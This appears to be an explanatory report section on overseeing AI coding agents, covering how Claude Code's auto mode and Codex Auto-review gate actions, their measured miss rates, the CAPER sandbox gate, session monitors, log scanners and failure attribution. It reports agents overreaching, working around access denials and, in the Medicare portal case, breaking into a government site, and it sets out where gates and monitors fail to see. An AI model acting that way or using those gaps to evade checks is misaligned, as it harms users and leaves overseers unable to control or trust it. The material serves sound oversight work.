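The bystander judged the code itself and did not need the agent's assurances, because anyone could compare the proposed lines with what a bug fix needs. Participants in the third Magentic-UI study could look things up too, but the marks they saw repeated the agent's account. An independent standard also made the clearest difference with silent defects. People who produced evidence that exposed the defect fixed it in 26 of 35 cases, compared with 2 of the other 36, although finding the right test is most of the work.

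A maintainer also usually knows the project well. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, though these groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. For this kind of review, an organisation should therefore favour knowledge of the subject over experience with the tool when choosing reviewers.

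The maintainer had no five-minute target like the one in the third Magentic-UI study. People who fixed a silent defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for people who missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. Those who fixed it also spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A manager who measures reviewers by visible activity could penalise the careful ones.

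A mistake would have hurt the maintainer's own users, whereas one participant in the silent-defect study said the tasks felt low-stakes and not worth more effort. Routine reviewers can lose the sense that their work has consequences. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) followed tutors for three months as they reviewed past conversations with an AI. The tutors found the work more stimulating once they could filter the conversations and choose what to focus on, but they remained unsure whether their interventions mattered. Telling reviewers what happened to the problems they reported would at least address that doubt.

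Finally, the maintainer could refuse the change, while the bystander could only warn. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists authority and access among an overseer's needs, along with skill, a sense of responsibility and a correct understanding of the situation. A reviewer who finds the public post in the upload session needs permission to take it down or the name of someone who has it.

### How to read a long record

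A reviewer who reads a long trajectory from the first line can easily follow the agent's reasoning and find each step sensible, so it is better to start with what changed and work backwards. The order below follows from the findings above, although the researchers did not test it as a procedure.

1. Before opening the agent's report, write down from the original request what should now be different and what should have stayed the same. For the upload session, today's report should be on the internal drive and nowhere else.
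2. Inspect the actual state. Open the drive, compare the files with their earlier versions, and check sent messages, published pages and changed permissions. Work that the agent left undone will show up here too.
3. Search the tool calls for actions that nobody can undo. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found commands such as recursive deletions and forced overwrites of shared code in 0.3% of 355,942 calls, or about one for every five sessions, so a person can read them all. Messages, payments and publications need a separate search. So do reads of passwords or keys and transfers to outside addresses, because a leak may leave every file unchanged.
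4. Trace each unexpected change and each irreversible action backwards. Find the command, then the source of its target and contents, then the instruction that authorised it. The trail from the public post leads to a failed login and to no instruction from the engineer, which makes it overreach. A trail that ends in text from a web page or a supplier's file suggests prompt injection.
5. For every result that the agent claims, find the call that verified it. If the report mentions passing tests, look for the test run and its output. If there is none, run the tests.
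6. Choose a requirement that the existing tests don't cover and try it with an example whose answer is known in advance, like the charge and the equal refund.
7. Read the remaining steps last, or a random sample of them if the record is too long. Look especially for places where the agent could not find something and made an assumption, as it did with the youth price at the aquarium.

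## Letting a model approve or block each action

If a pre-action gate had been running in the upload session, a second model would have approved or blocked the public post without interrupting the engineer. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer this kind of gate in their coding agents. The two gates differ in which actions they check and how much information they give the reviewing model.

### Claude Code's auto mode

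Claude Code puts each action through a fixed series of checks, and the first one that applies decides. Anthropic's documentation from November 2026 sets out the order:

1. Permission rules written by users and administrators come first. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule brings up a prompt and an allow rule lets the action run. Auto mode suspends the broadest allow rules, such as one covering every Python command, but narrow rules such as `npm test` stay in force.
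2. The agent can read files and edit those in its working directory without any check. The exceptions include a few protected files, such as the agent's own settings and scripts that run whenever a terminal opens.
3. Nearly everything else goes to a separate model, the classifier, which allows or blocks it. This covers shell commands, web requests and file changes outside the working directory. Commands that would delete a critical folder, such as the user's home folder, bring up a prompt instead, and Claude Code denies them if nobody answers within two minutes.

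In the upload session, the agent could read the log and edit the script without approval. The classifier would approve or block the command that runs the script and, later, the command that posts the report.

Claude Code gives the classifier the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (apart from reads and searches) and the project's file of standing instructions. It withholds the agent's messages and the results of the tool calls. For the public post, the classifier would have the engineer's request about the internal drive and a command naming a public site. It would not have the rejected login or any reason the agent gave for posting elsewhere. Anthropic describes these inputs for checks that Claude Code itself sends, but in many sessions Anthropic's servers now do the checking.

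As Anthropic described it in March 2026, the classifier works in two stages. The first stage outputs only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage reviews the same material and reasons before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage seldom runs.

The classifier's hard-deny rules block an action whatever the user has said, according to Anthropic's configuration guide. Its soft-deny rules block an action unless a listed exception applies or the user asks for that exact action. For example, "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but "force-push this branch" does. The built-in hard-deny rule covers sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

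Organisations can add rules in plain English, and three details can catch them out:

- The classifier at first trusts only the working directory and the shared repositories already connected to it. It would treat the internal drive as an outside destination until someone listed it as trusted.
- A custom list replaces the built-in one unless it contains the entry `"$defaults"`. An administrator who adds one hard-deny rule and forgets this entry removes the built-in rule against sending data out.
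- A developer's personal exception can lift an organisation's soft-deny rule. For a limit that nobody can lift, the administrator needs a deny rule in the centrally managed settings, which applies before the classifier is involved.

A user can also set a limit in conversation, such as "don't push". The classifier rereads the conversation at every check and blocks actions that would break the limit until the user lifts it. But Claude Code shortens long conversations, and if it drops the message that set the limit, the classifier no longer enforces that limit.

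After a block, the agent usually receives the name of the rule it broke and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code's auto mode pauses and permission prompts return until the user approves the prompted action. Nobody can answer a prompt in an unattended run. In March 2026, Claude Code ended such runs when blocks reached either limit. According to the November documentation, it now only refuses the action, and the agent keeps working. An organisation that runs agents overnight should therefore set its own alert for repeated blocks.

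Agents that delegate work need extra checks. When Claude Code's main agent starts a helper, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so anything the helper does to follow it looks authorised. The classifier therefore checks the instruction before the helper starts, then each of the helper's actions, and then the helper's work as a whole when it finishes. The last check can only attach a warning to the helper's report, because the actions have already run.

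### Codex's Auto-review

A Codex agent must request approval to go beyond its sandbox. With auto-review, a second Codex agent answers the request in the user's place, according to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*. The requests may concern network access, edits outside the workspace, new websites in the browser, or connected-app calls that could change something. Auto-review does not check anything the agent does inside the sandbox.

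In the upload session, the agent could repair the script without review. It would need approval for both the upload to the internal drive and the public post, because both use the network.

Codex gives its reviewing agent more material than Claude Code's classifier gets. The reviewer receives the user's messages, the working agent's visible updates, and the relevant tool calls and their results, but not the working agent's hidden reasoning. In the drive example, the results would show that the drive had rejected the login. The reviewer can also look things up without changing anything, though it rarely does.

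The reviewer also grades each action's risk. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead if the policy allows them. A high-risk action also needs sufficient authorisation from the user. The reviewer denies every critical-risk action. If the review fails or times out, the action does not run.

When the reviewer denies an action, Codex gives the working agent the reviewer's reasons and tells it to find a materially safer path or ask the user, not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. Trębacz and colleagues report that inside OpenAI, the agent found an acceptable solution after more than half of denials. Codex aborts the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry, but the retry still goes through the reviewer, which can deny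 it again.

### What runs by default in late 2026

Interactive Claude Code sessions in a terminal or VS Code now start in auto mode. Since a later update, scripted runs start in Manual mode and refuse any call that needs approval unless a rule or another program approves it. Manual mode is also the default for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most of its Claude apps on three paid plans.

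Codex users have to choose Auto-review. In OpenAI's documentation from May 2026, approval requests go to the user unless someone changes the setting.

### The developers' error rates

Trębacz and colleagues published figures for Auto-review in April 2026. Anthropic had published its figures for auto mode a month earlier.

| Gate | Test cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Codex Auto-review | Constructed overreach: unintended data transfers, weakened security, irreversible operations | 90.3% caught |
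| Codex Auto-review | Constructed prompt injections meant to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data | 99.3% caught |
| Codex Auto-review | All constructed prompt injections, including destructive deletions and data tampering | 90.2% caught |
| Codex Auto-review | Trajectories from the hard version of a test called MonitoringBench | At least one action blocked in 96.1% |
| Codex Auto-review | Requests that users inside OpenAI had approved, March 2026 | 99.1% approved |
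| Claude Code auto mode | 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Claude Code auto mode | 52 real cases of overreach | 17% missed |
| Claude Code auto mode | 1,000 constructed attempts to send data outside | 5.7% missed |

Two of OpenAI's figures are easy to misread. The MonitoringBench result counts a trajectory as caught if the gate would have blocked any action in it, even if that action wasn't the harmful one. The 99.1% is how often the gate agreed with users, who approve nearly everything. Some of the remaining 0.9% may have been requests the users should have refused. OpenAI also doesn't report how many cases it tested, so readers can't calculate the uncertainty in its catch rates.

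The gate missed 17% of Anthropic's 52 cases, or about nine, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30% for the miss rate on cases like these. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which a gate may well miss more often.

Anthropic also reported that the first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the overreach cases and 1.8% of the attempts to send data outside, but blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls. By adding the second stage, Anthropic gave up some safety for convenience. The second stage prevented about 810 unnecessary blocks on the 10,000 ordinary calls but let through about five more of the 52 overreach cases.

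In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but accepted weak evidence that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force push. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

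### When the user's permission is unclear

An outside test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), focused on this weakness. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 requests in which the user's aim is clear but the exact target, the reach of the action or the level of risk is not. The tasks were clearing old branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting build files, according to Machine Heart's summary of the research, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Claude Opus, another Anthropic model, judged whether each was authorised, and people verified its judgements.

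The gate missed 81.0% of the unauthorised actions (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%). The counts below, calculated from the published rates and totals, separate the actions the classifier examined from the file edits that bypassed it.

| | Examined by the classifier | Not examined | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions | 91 | 51 | 142 |
| Unauthorised actions missed | 64 (70.3%) | 51 (100%) | 115 (81.0%) |
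| Authorised actions | 69 | 42 | 111 |
| Authorised actions wrongly blocked | 22 (31.9%) | 0 | 22 (19.8%) |

Most of the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17% comes from the ambiguity of the requests. Even among the actions that the classifier examined, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones. It blocked the other 30%, but it also blocked 32% of the authorised actions, so its decisions did not separate the two on these requests. Making the classifier stricter or more lenient would not fix that.

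The unexamined edits raise the miss rate from 70% to 81%. Anthropic allows edits within the project without examining them because version control records them and a person can review them later. That is reasonable for source code, but less so for a file that records or controls the state of a running system. In the build-file tasks, the expected command-line tool was unavailable, and agents edited the state files directly. The gate missed 92.9% of unauthorised actions in those tasks. Agents might edit state files directly less often in an environment with working tools.

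Differences in the version tested probably explain little of the gap, because both figures date from spring 2026 and both tests used Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic has since added rules and context, and the classifier's default model is now Sonnet 5, so both figures apply less well today. But part of the problem remains, because edits in the working directory still skip the classifier.

Machine Heart also reports a miss rate of 94.4% for actions on a single object and 77.6% for those with the widest reach. The false-alarm rate rose from 9.2% in low-risk environments to 34.8% in high-risk ones. The classifier thus seems to respond more to signs of danger, such as a bulk deletion or a production system, than to whether the user chose that target. Deleting a single wrong branch shows few of these signs because it looks much like deleting the right one.

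The 81% figure shows the risk of starting infrastructure work from a loosely worded request, but it isn't a forecast for ordinary work, where most requests are less ambiguous. If an engineer names the job to cancel, the gate can check the command against the request.

### What to show the gate

Anthropic withholds the agent's messages from the classifier so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. For example, an agent may write that a target is definitely its own, and a classifier that reads this may treat the claim as true. Withholding tool results also keeps most planted text away from the classifier.

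Anthropic chose to give the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls after testing other inputs on its overreach cases. The classifier did worse when it also received the agent's messages and tool results. It missed the fewest cases when it received only the tool calls, but it blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

Without tool results, the classifier lacks some facts. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or invented it. Codex's reviewer could check the earlier search result, but it also reads material that an outsider may have written. OpenAI has not published a comparison of its reviewer with and without tool results, so we don't know which works better.

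Software can also give the classifier selected facts without passing on everything the agent has read. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks for uncommitted changes and gives the result to the classifier. It also checks whether code is going to a public or private repository. Anthropic added this kind of context after testing by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. These facts especially help with simple mistakes, because the user's request may not reveal that a folder contains a day's unsaved work.

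In OpenAI's evaluations, stronger reviewing models were better at recognising risk and working out what the user intended. In April 2026, Auto-review ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting. Claude Code users can now choose a different model for the classifier, although a stronger one would have no more information about the job number.

### Judging what a command does

Even a strong model that sees the whole conversation can't judge a command whose effect depends on a file it hasn't read. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and rebuild the program. The agent proposes `make clean && make`. This command follows instructions in a file called the Makefile, so in one project it deletes the build folder, and in another it deletes the source code and the project's history.

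Their system, CAPER, runs the command first and decides afterwards:

1. It saves a snapshot of the container, the isolated environment in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with the network switched off, records what the command does and holds back the output.
3. It condenses the record into a short report of changed files, attempted connections, output and any reading of passwords or keys. In the tests the median report was 0.9 kilobytes, down from 62.5 for the full record.
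4. A separate model receives the user's task, the conversation, the command and the report, and allows or blocks the command.
5. If the model allows it, CAPER keeps the changes and passes the output to the agent. If not, CAPER restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

Wu and colleagues tested CAPER on 682 tasks from SABER, a set of ordinary-looking development requests that can lead to harm. They also built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. They paired each of these with a task that has the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking the harmless version is always a false alarm.

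The fairest comparison of auto mode and CAPER is inside Claude Code, where both gates used the same agent and the same approving model. On SABER, harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode and 10.0% with CAPER. On the hidden-harm tasks, it occurred in 62.7% with auto mode and 6.9% with CAPER. Auto mode blocked the harmful command in 3.9% of the hidden-harm tasks and the matching command in 3.9% of their harmless twins, which is expected because it had no information to tell them apart. The researchers used the open model GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna as the approving model, so the results test auto mode's design but don't give the product's error rates with Anthropic's own models.

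In their own agent setup, Wu and colleagues also varied what the approving model received:

| Approving model | What it received | Hidden-harm tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Standard | Full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Standard | Full conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Standard | Full conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
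| Standard | Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |
| Weaker | Full conversation | 25.5% | 53.9% |
| Weaker | Full conversation and observed effects | 33.3% | 4.9% |

More conversation made the model stricter but no better at telling harmful tools from harmless ones. A prediction of a tool's effects reduced harm about as much as observing them did, but the model remained unsure and still blocked most of the harmless twins. Observing the effects nearly eliminated these false alarms.

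When shown an action's observed effects, the standard model did best without the conversation. This may be specific to this test, because the hidden harm always affected a file unrelated to the request. When the same deletion could be either the task or a mistake, as in AmPermBench, the gate's input must include the user's request. With observed effects, the weaker model raised far fewer false alarms but prevented no more harm, so better evidence does not make up for a weak model.

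Checking effects after each action worked less well. The researchers also tested YoloFS, the file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. It showed the agent its changes after each command, and the agent had to undo any damage. Harm remained in 35.3% of the hidden-harm tasks. No person did the final review that YoloFS is designed for, so the figure measures only how well the agent corrected itself.

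CAPER adds little delay. The median decision took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report, and the sandbox added half a second for an allowed command. Its strictness is a bigger drawback. In SABER, CAPER blocked at least one command in 78.8% of tasks, and the agent completed 48.6% of tasks without harm, compared with 57.4% when it needed no approval. SABER has no harmless versions of its tasks for comparison, so we don't know how many of those blocks were unnecessary.

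The researchers tested their own system and ran each task once. They also corrected SABER's scoring, which had counted some harmless commands as harmful. CAPER had the lowest rate of harm under both the original and corrected scoring.

A larger limitation is that CAPER can reverse only what happens inside its container, so it had to keep the network off. In the upload session, it would have recorded the attempt to reach the public site before any data left, but it would also have blocked the legitimate upload to the internal drive. Each report also covers only one run, and a program may behave differently the next time. CAPER is therefore best suited to scripts, builds and local data changes, where a command can do a lot of damage without the network.

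### What a gate cannot see

Wu and colleagues point out that in Codex's default setup, most of the harm in their tests would never reach the reviewer, because it happens inside the workspace, where Codex needs no approval. OpenAI's 90.3% is therefore no evidence that the reviewer would stop an agent from destroying source files in its own working folder, so backups or version control have to protect those files.

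In Claude Code, narrow allow rules leave a similar gap, because the commands they cover skip the classifier. Administrators can turn on `classifyAllShell`, which suspends all allow rules for shell commands in auto mode. Routine commands then have to wait for the classifier.

A gate reviews proposed actions one at a time, and only those that reach it. Trębacz and colleagues caution that Auto-review does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intent. Such a model could make a request that looks harmless, or stay inside the sandbox and make no request. In testing, they also found that the reviewer could be misled into approving commands.

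Trębacz and colleagues recommend also monitoring the chain of thought to detect hidden intent. Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

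## Having a model read whole sessions afterwards

A session monitor would read the whole upload session: the engineer's request, the rejected login, the agent's reasoning, the command that posted the report and the closing message. Claude Code's gate would see only the request and the tool calls.

Some misconduct is visible only over many steps. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes an agent inside OpenAI that got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it before switching to an approach that respected the limit. Some of those steps did not look suspicious by themselves. If the log includes the agent's reasoning, a monitor can also find plans that the agent considered and dropped. Codex's gate does not review work inside the sandbox, such as the deletion of source files, but a monitor can.

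When a model reads a session only after it ends, the harm may already be done. By the time a monitor reads the upload session, the report is public. An alarm still helps if someone can limit the damage, for instance by replacing a leaked password, or if the same fault is likely to recur. After the "Access is denied" case, OpenAI found that its own instructions to the agent had encouraged the behaviour. It rewrote them, and similar incidents became rarer but did not stop.

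### OpenAI's monitor of its own coding agents

That case came from a monitor that OpenAI runs on its employees' coding agents and described publicly in March 2026. According to Tarre, the model GPT-5.4 Thinking reads the full conversation, including the agent's reasoning, tool calls and their results. Less than 0.1% of the traffic goes unmonitored, mostly from custom or local setups. Within 30 minutes after a session ends, the monitor assigns it a category and a severity and alerts the safety and security teams. People read only the sessions it flags as suspicious, which also limits how much of an employee's work others see.

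In five months the monitor read tens of millions of trajectories. No real session reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for conduct such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 reached the moderate level, many of them in tests where staff deliberately provoked bad behaviour. That is about seven alerts a day, or at most one per 20,000 trajectories, so a small team could investigate them all. The agents may seldom misbehave, but the low number of alerts could also mean that the monitor misses most misbehaviour.

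OpenAI answers that doubt by saying that the monitor flagged every interaction employees had reported through other channels. This tests the monitor only on faults that people noticed, which were probably easier to detect than the rest. Suppose agents misbehave in 100 sessions and employees report ten. A monitor that flags those ten, but only 30 of the other 90, would fit OpenAI's description and still miss 60% of the bad sessions. The result is also weaker evidence if there were few reports. If employees had reported only five cases, a monitor that misses a third of such cases would still have flagged all five about one time in eight.

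The monitor also found incidents that nobody had reported, which is better evidence that it is worth running but still doesn't show what share of incidents it catches. OpenAI says it can't yet measure the miss rate on ordinary traffic with confidence. OpenAI's latest monitor made no errors in a separate test where an agent tries to sabotage code changes, but the company considers that test easier than real use in several respects.

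OpenAI also wants the monitor to work faster and perhaps eventually to check actions before they run. The monitor it described in July 2026 partly meets this goal because it can pause a session.

### Building a scanner for unauthorised data transfers

A smaller organisation can start by looking for one kind of fault. Dubois and colleagues, from AISI and six other organisations, describe how to build a scanner, their term for any automated check that searches logs for a pattern. A scanner can be a simple text search or a model with instructions. Their example uses an open-source library called Inspect Scout to detect refusals, where an agent declines to do its task. The steps below adapt the procedure to detect unauthorised data transfers.

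1. Define the question. "Do our agents leak data?" is a reasonable start, but too vague for a scanner. A more precise version asks whether an agent sent internal material anywhere that neither the user nor the organisation's rules allowed.
2. Prepare the logs. Dubois and colleagues removed incomplete sessions in their example. Here it is safer to keep them, because an agent may have sent a file before the session broke off. Replace each password with a label such as "database password", so that the scanner can detect that one left without the log storing it again. Then add what the logs lack, such as a list of approved destinations and which code repositories are public. Include records of network traffic if the sandbox keeps them, since a command like `python3 upload.py` doesn't reveal where the data went.
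3. Read some sessions by hand. Take a random sample, and add sessions with errors such as "permission denied", because the agent in the upload session turned to the public site after a rejected login. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading the few turns before and after a moment of interest, for example five each way, which can be more useful than reading a whole session.
4. Name an observable signal. Nobody can observe carelessness in a log, but a transfer leaves traces. The scanner needs to find material leaving the system, its destination, the source of its contents and what the user allowed. A simple program can often find the first two. Comparing the contents with the user's request takes a model.
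5. Write the scanner. A program picks out every outgoing transfer, and a model reads each one together with the user's messages and the surrounding steps. The model explains its judgement, cites the lines it relied on and then chooses a label from the table below. Dubois and colleagues ask for citations because scanners sometimes report things that are not in the log. The instructions should also state that the session is over and that the model's job is to grade it. In the refusal example, the model sometimes carried on with the agent's task instead.
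6. Run it on a few sessions. Dubois and colleagues started with ten, then added ten more. Read every result, and run the scanner again on the same sessions. If a label changes between runs, its definition is probably too vague.
7. Refine it. Correct the definitions wherever the labels are wrong, but don't write a special rule for each odd case. A second model can help, because the sessions on which the two disagree are the ones a person should read. Models sometimes favour output from models similar to themselves, so the second should preferably come from another developer.

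| Label | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No transfer | No material left the system | The agent only downloaded a file |
| Allowed | The user or a standing rule allowed both the contents and the destination | The agent uploads the test report to the internal drive |
| Attempted | The agent tried a transfer that nobody had allowed, and something stopped it | A gate blocks the public post |
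| Unauthorised | The contents or the destination went beyond what anyone had allowed | The report appears on the public site |
| Unclear | The log does not settle what left, where it went or what the user wanted | A script runs, but there is no network record |

The definitions are likely to need the most work. A first version that covered only the destination would label the invoice email described by Hossain and colleagues as allowed, despite the raw rows in the attachment, so the table also mentions contents. Dubois and colleagues had a similar problem when some agents gave up and claimed that a task was impossible, and broadened their definition of an indirect refusal to include this.

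A scanner that reads reasoning also needs to distinguish ideas the agent rejects from actions it attempts. An agent may consider a public link, decide against it and ask the engineer instead, which is what a user would want. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) followed the same guide to build a scanner for mismatches between a model's reasoning and its answer. It instructs the scanner to separate the options a model explores from the conclusion it reaches. A scanner for data transfers can report a rejected idea separately or ignore it, but shouldn't count it as an attempted transfer.

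The program in step 5 saves money because the model reads only part of each log, but if the program misses a transfer, the model won't read it. In the refusal example, a search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found only a few cases, because models refused in many different ways. It is therefore worth having the model also read some complete sessions in which the program found nothing. People also have to compare the scanner's labels with their own before relying on the alarms, and again whenever the model changes.

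### Finding the step where a session went wrong

After an alarm, someone has to find out where the session first went wrong. Researchers call this failure attribution and test it on failed sessions. Two collections from 2025, TRAIL and Who&When, contain sessions in which people marked the errors. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive error as the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the task succeed.

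The simplest method gives a model the whole log and asks for the step. DeFA, the researchers' own method, works in stages:

1. It splits a long log into segments. The model reads one segment in full, with summaries of the others.
2. The model records which steps used the results of which earlier steps.
3. It lists steps that may have broken the task's requirements, then traces each one back to its source and forward to its effects.
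4. A final call compares the suspects and asks whether a correct step at that point would have saved the task.

In one example, an agent retrieved a film ranking at step 12, a second agent overlooked a film in it at step 16, and the wrong total appeared at step 19. DeFA's answer was step 16, the same as in Who&When.

Deng and colleagues ran both methods with three recent models from Chinese developers. They used all 184 sessions of Who&When and 300 text sessions from a newer collection, Who&When Pro. The ranges span the results for the three models.

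| | Who&When | Who&When Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Exact step, whole log at once | 15–18% | 68–72% |
| Exact step, DeFA | 49–53% | 76–80% |
| Within three steps, whole log at once | 61–73% | 89–92% |
| Within three steps, DeFA | 69–72% | 93–95% |

The two collections differ so much partly because of how researchers made them. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the researchers behind Who&When Pro inserted errors into successful sessions and kept only the sessions that then failed. This firmly establishes the cause of each failure, but an inserted error may be easy to spot. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in Who&When Pro that can help a model guess the answer. Another collection, AFTraj, mixes inserted and natural errors. On it, a simple classifier that reads one turn at a time tied overall with GPT-4.1, a much larger model, doing better on the inserted errors and worse on the natural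 ones.

For natural failures, 50% is therefore a better guide than 80%. With 184 sessions, even that figure is uncertain by about seven percentage points either way, and Deng and colleagues were testing their own method. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that the labels used as correct answers are often ambiguous and that marking the decisive step may take considerable expertise.

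A person investigating an alarm may not need the exact step if they will read the surrounding steps anyway, so giving the model the whole log at once may be enough. On Who&When, this method came within three steps of the error about as often as DeFA did, and slightly more often with one of the three models. But in roughly three cases out of ten, the error is further away, so a reviewer who finds nothing nearby should trace the bad result back to its source instead of dismissing the alarm. *Transect* (2026) presents a tool, built on Inspect Scout, that makes this easier by turning a long log into an overview of the agent's activities with links to the original passages.

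The exact step matters more when software acts on the answer with no person involved. Deng and colleagues gave DeFA's diagnoses to a program that turns past sessions into written lessons for an agent. Accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the program's usual method.

These tests start with sessions known to have failed, whereas a monitor must first detect that something is wrong. Overreach may not cause a failure. In the upload session, the agent did get the report online, so a method that looks for the cause of a wrong result might find nothing to explain.

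### Dependence on readable reasoning

OpenAI's monitor reads the agent's reasoning, but not every organisation can do this because, as Dubois and colleagues point out, access to the reasoning depends on the model and the setup. Without it, a monitor could still find the public post in the upload session, because the command is in the log. It would have more trouble deciding whether the agent had knowingly chosen a public site or mistaken it for an internal one. It would also miss any plan the agent had not yet acted on.

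Even when the reasoning is available, it may become less informative. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had lower monitorability (how well a monitor can detect misconduct from what a model writes and does) than before. The results OpenAI published in March came from earlier agents, so a buyer can't assume they hold for GPT-6 Astra.

An agent's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic avoids this risk in its gate by withholding the agent's messages. A session monitor that reads everything has more evidence of the agent's intent but lacks this protection.

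An organisation can measure how much a scanner depends on the agent's reasoning by running it twice on the same known cases, once with the reasoning and once without. The scanner for data transfers should lose little accuracy without it, because it relies mainly on tool calls and network records. A scanner for signs that an agent is knowingly ignoring its instructions would probably lose much more. Dubois and colleagues report that current scanners show promise with explicit signs, such as an agent writing that it will cheat on a test, but that results vary and subtle signs are harder to detect. The comparison is worth repeating whenever the agent moves to a new model.

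### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an experimental OpenAI model got into a website of Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Its task was to research public spending on medicines for skin conditions. According to OpenAI's statement, which IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces at length, the model ran commands on the site, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had opened anyone's medical records.

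The government learned of this almost three months later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days after the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
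| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address where the public can report security problems | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security team finds the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | The team confirms the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| About 19 September | The news has reached the Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security bodies | 92 |

After the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI began reviewing old training and evaluation runs and found the access. The review covered billions of runs, so software must have done most of the reading. It is unclear whether a model or a person first noticed the Medicare session, or what made it stand out.

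The March 2026 monitor evidently did not alert anyone to the case in June. Its 99.9% coverage figure referred to employees' use of coding agents, but OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) reports that the access occurred during internal training and evaluation. The agent was therefore probably outside the monitored traffic. Anyone given a coverage figure should ask which sessions it includes and whether the organisation also runs agents outside them.

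Services Australia had not noticed the intrusion either, so an agent's operator can't count on the affected organization to report one. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that the intrusion "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would also examine why its systems had failed to detect the breach.

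A faster monitor could have removed most of the first 54 days, but it would not have shortened the 29 days between OpenAI's record of the incident and its email. Kwon explained that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. But the extra time did not produce a reliable account. In the email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the statement from late September listed credentials among what the model had retrieved. Kwon told the hearing that it is better to inform those affected early, even with partial information.

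KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI now also monitors models in training in real time, and that an alarm goes off if they use the internet in ways they shouldn't. Kwon said this let OpenAI tell the New South Wales government about another intrusion within 48 hours.

Real-time alarms cannot check sessions that have already ended. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI is searching its records back to November 2025, which it can do only because it kept them. An organisation that deletes its logs after 30 days could not have found the Medicare access in August, even with a perfect scanner. Anthropic similarly searched hundreds of millions of transcripts after the Hugging Face incident and told the hearing that it had found no unauthorised access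 to Australian government systems. The strength of that evidence depends on what share of such cases the search would have caught.

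## Human and automated review tested on the same actions

The error rates above for people and for gates come from different tests, so they can't show whether a person or a model should answer a given request. Two studies from August 2026 tested people and models on the same actions. Anthropic used dangerous commands in coding sessions, and auto mode did far better than people. Ting Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* used everyday errands, and a model identified every bad action, but people then approved nearly half of them.

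### One dangerous command for each tester

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt had changed, so the dangerous command could not run. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with auto mode's decisions on the same commands.

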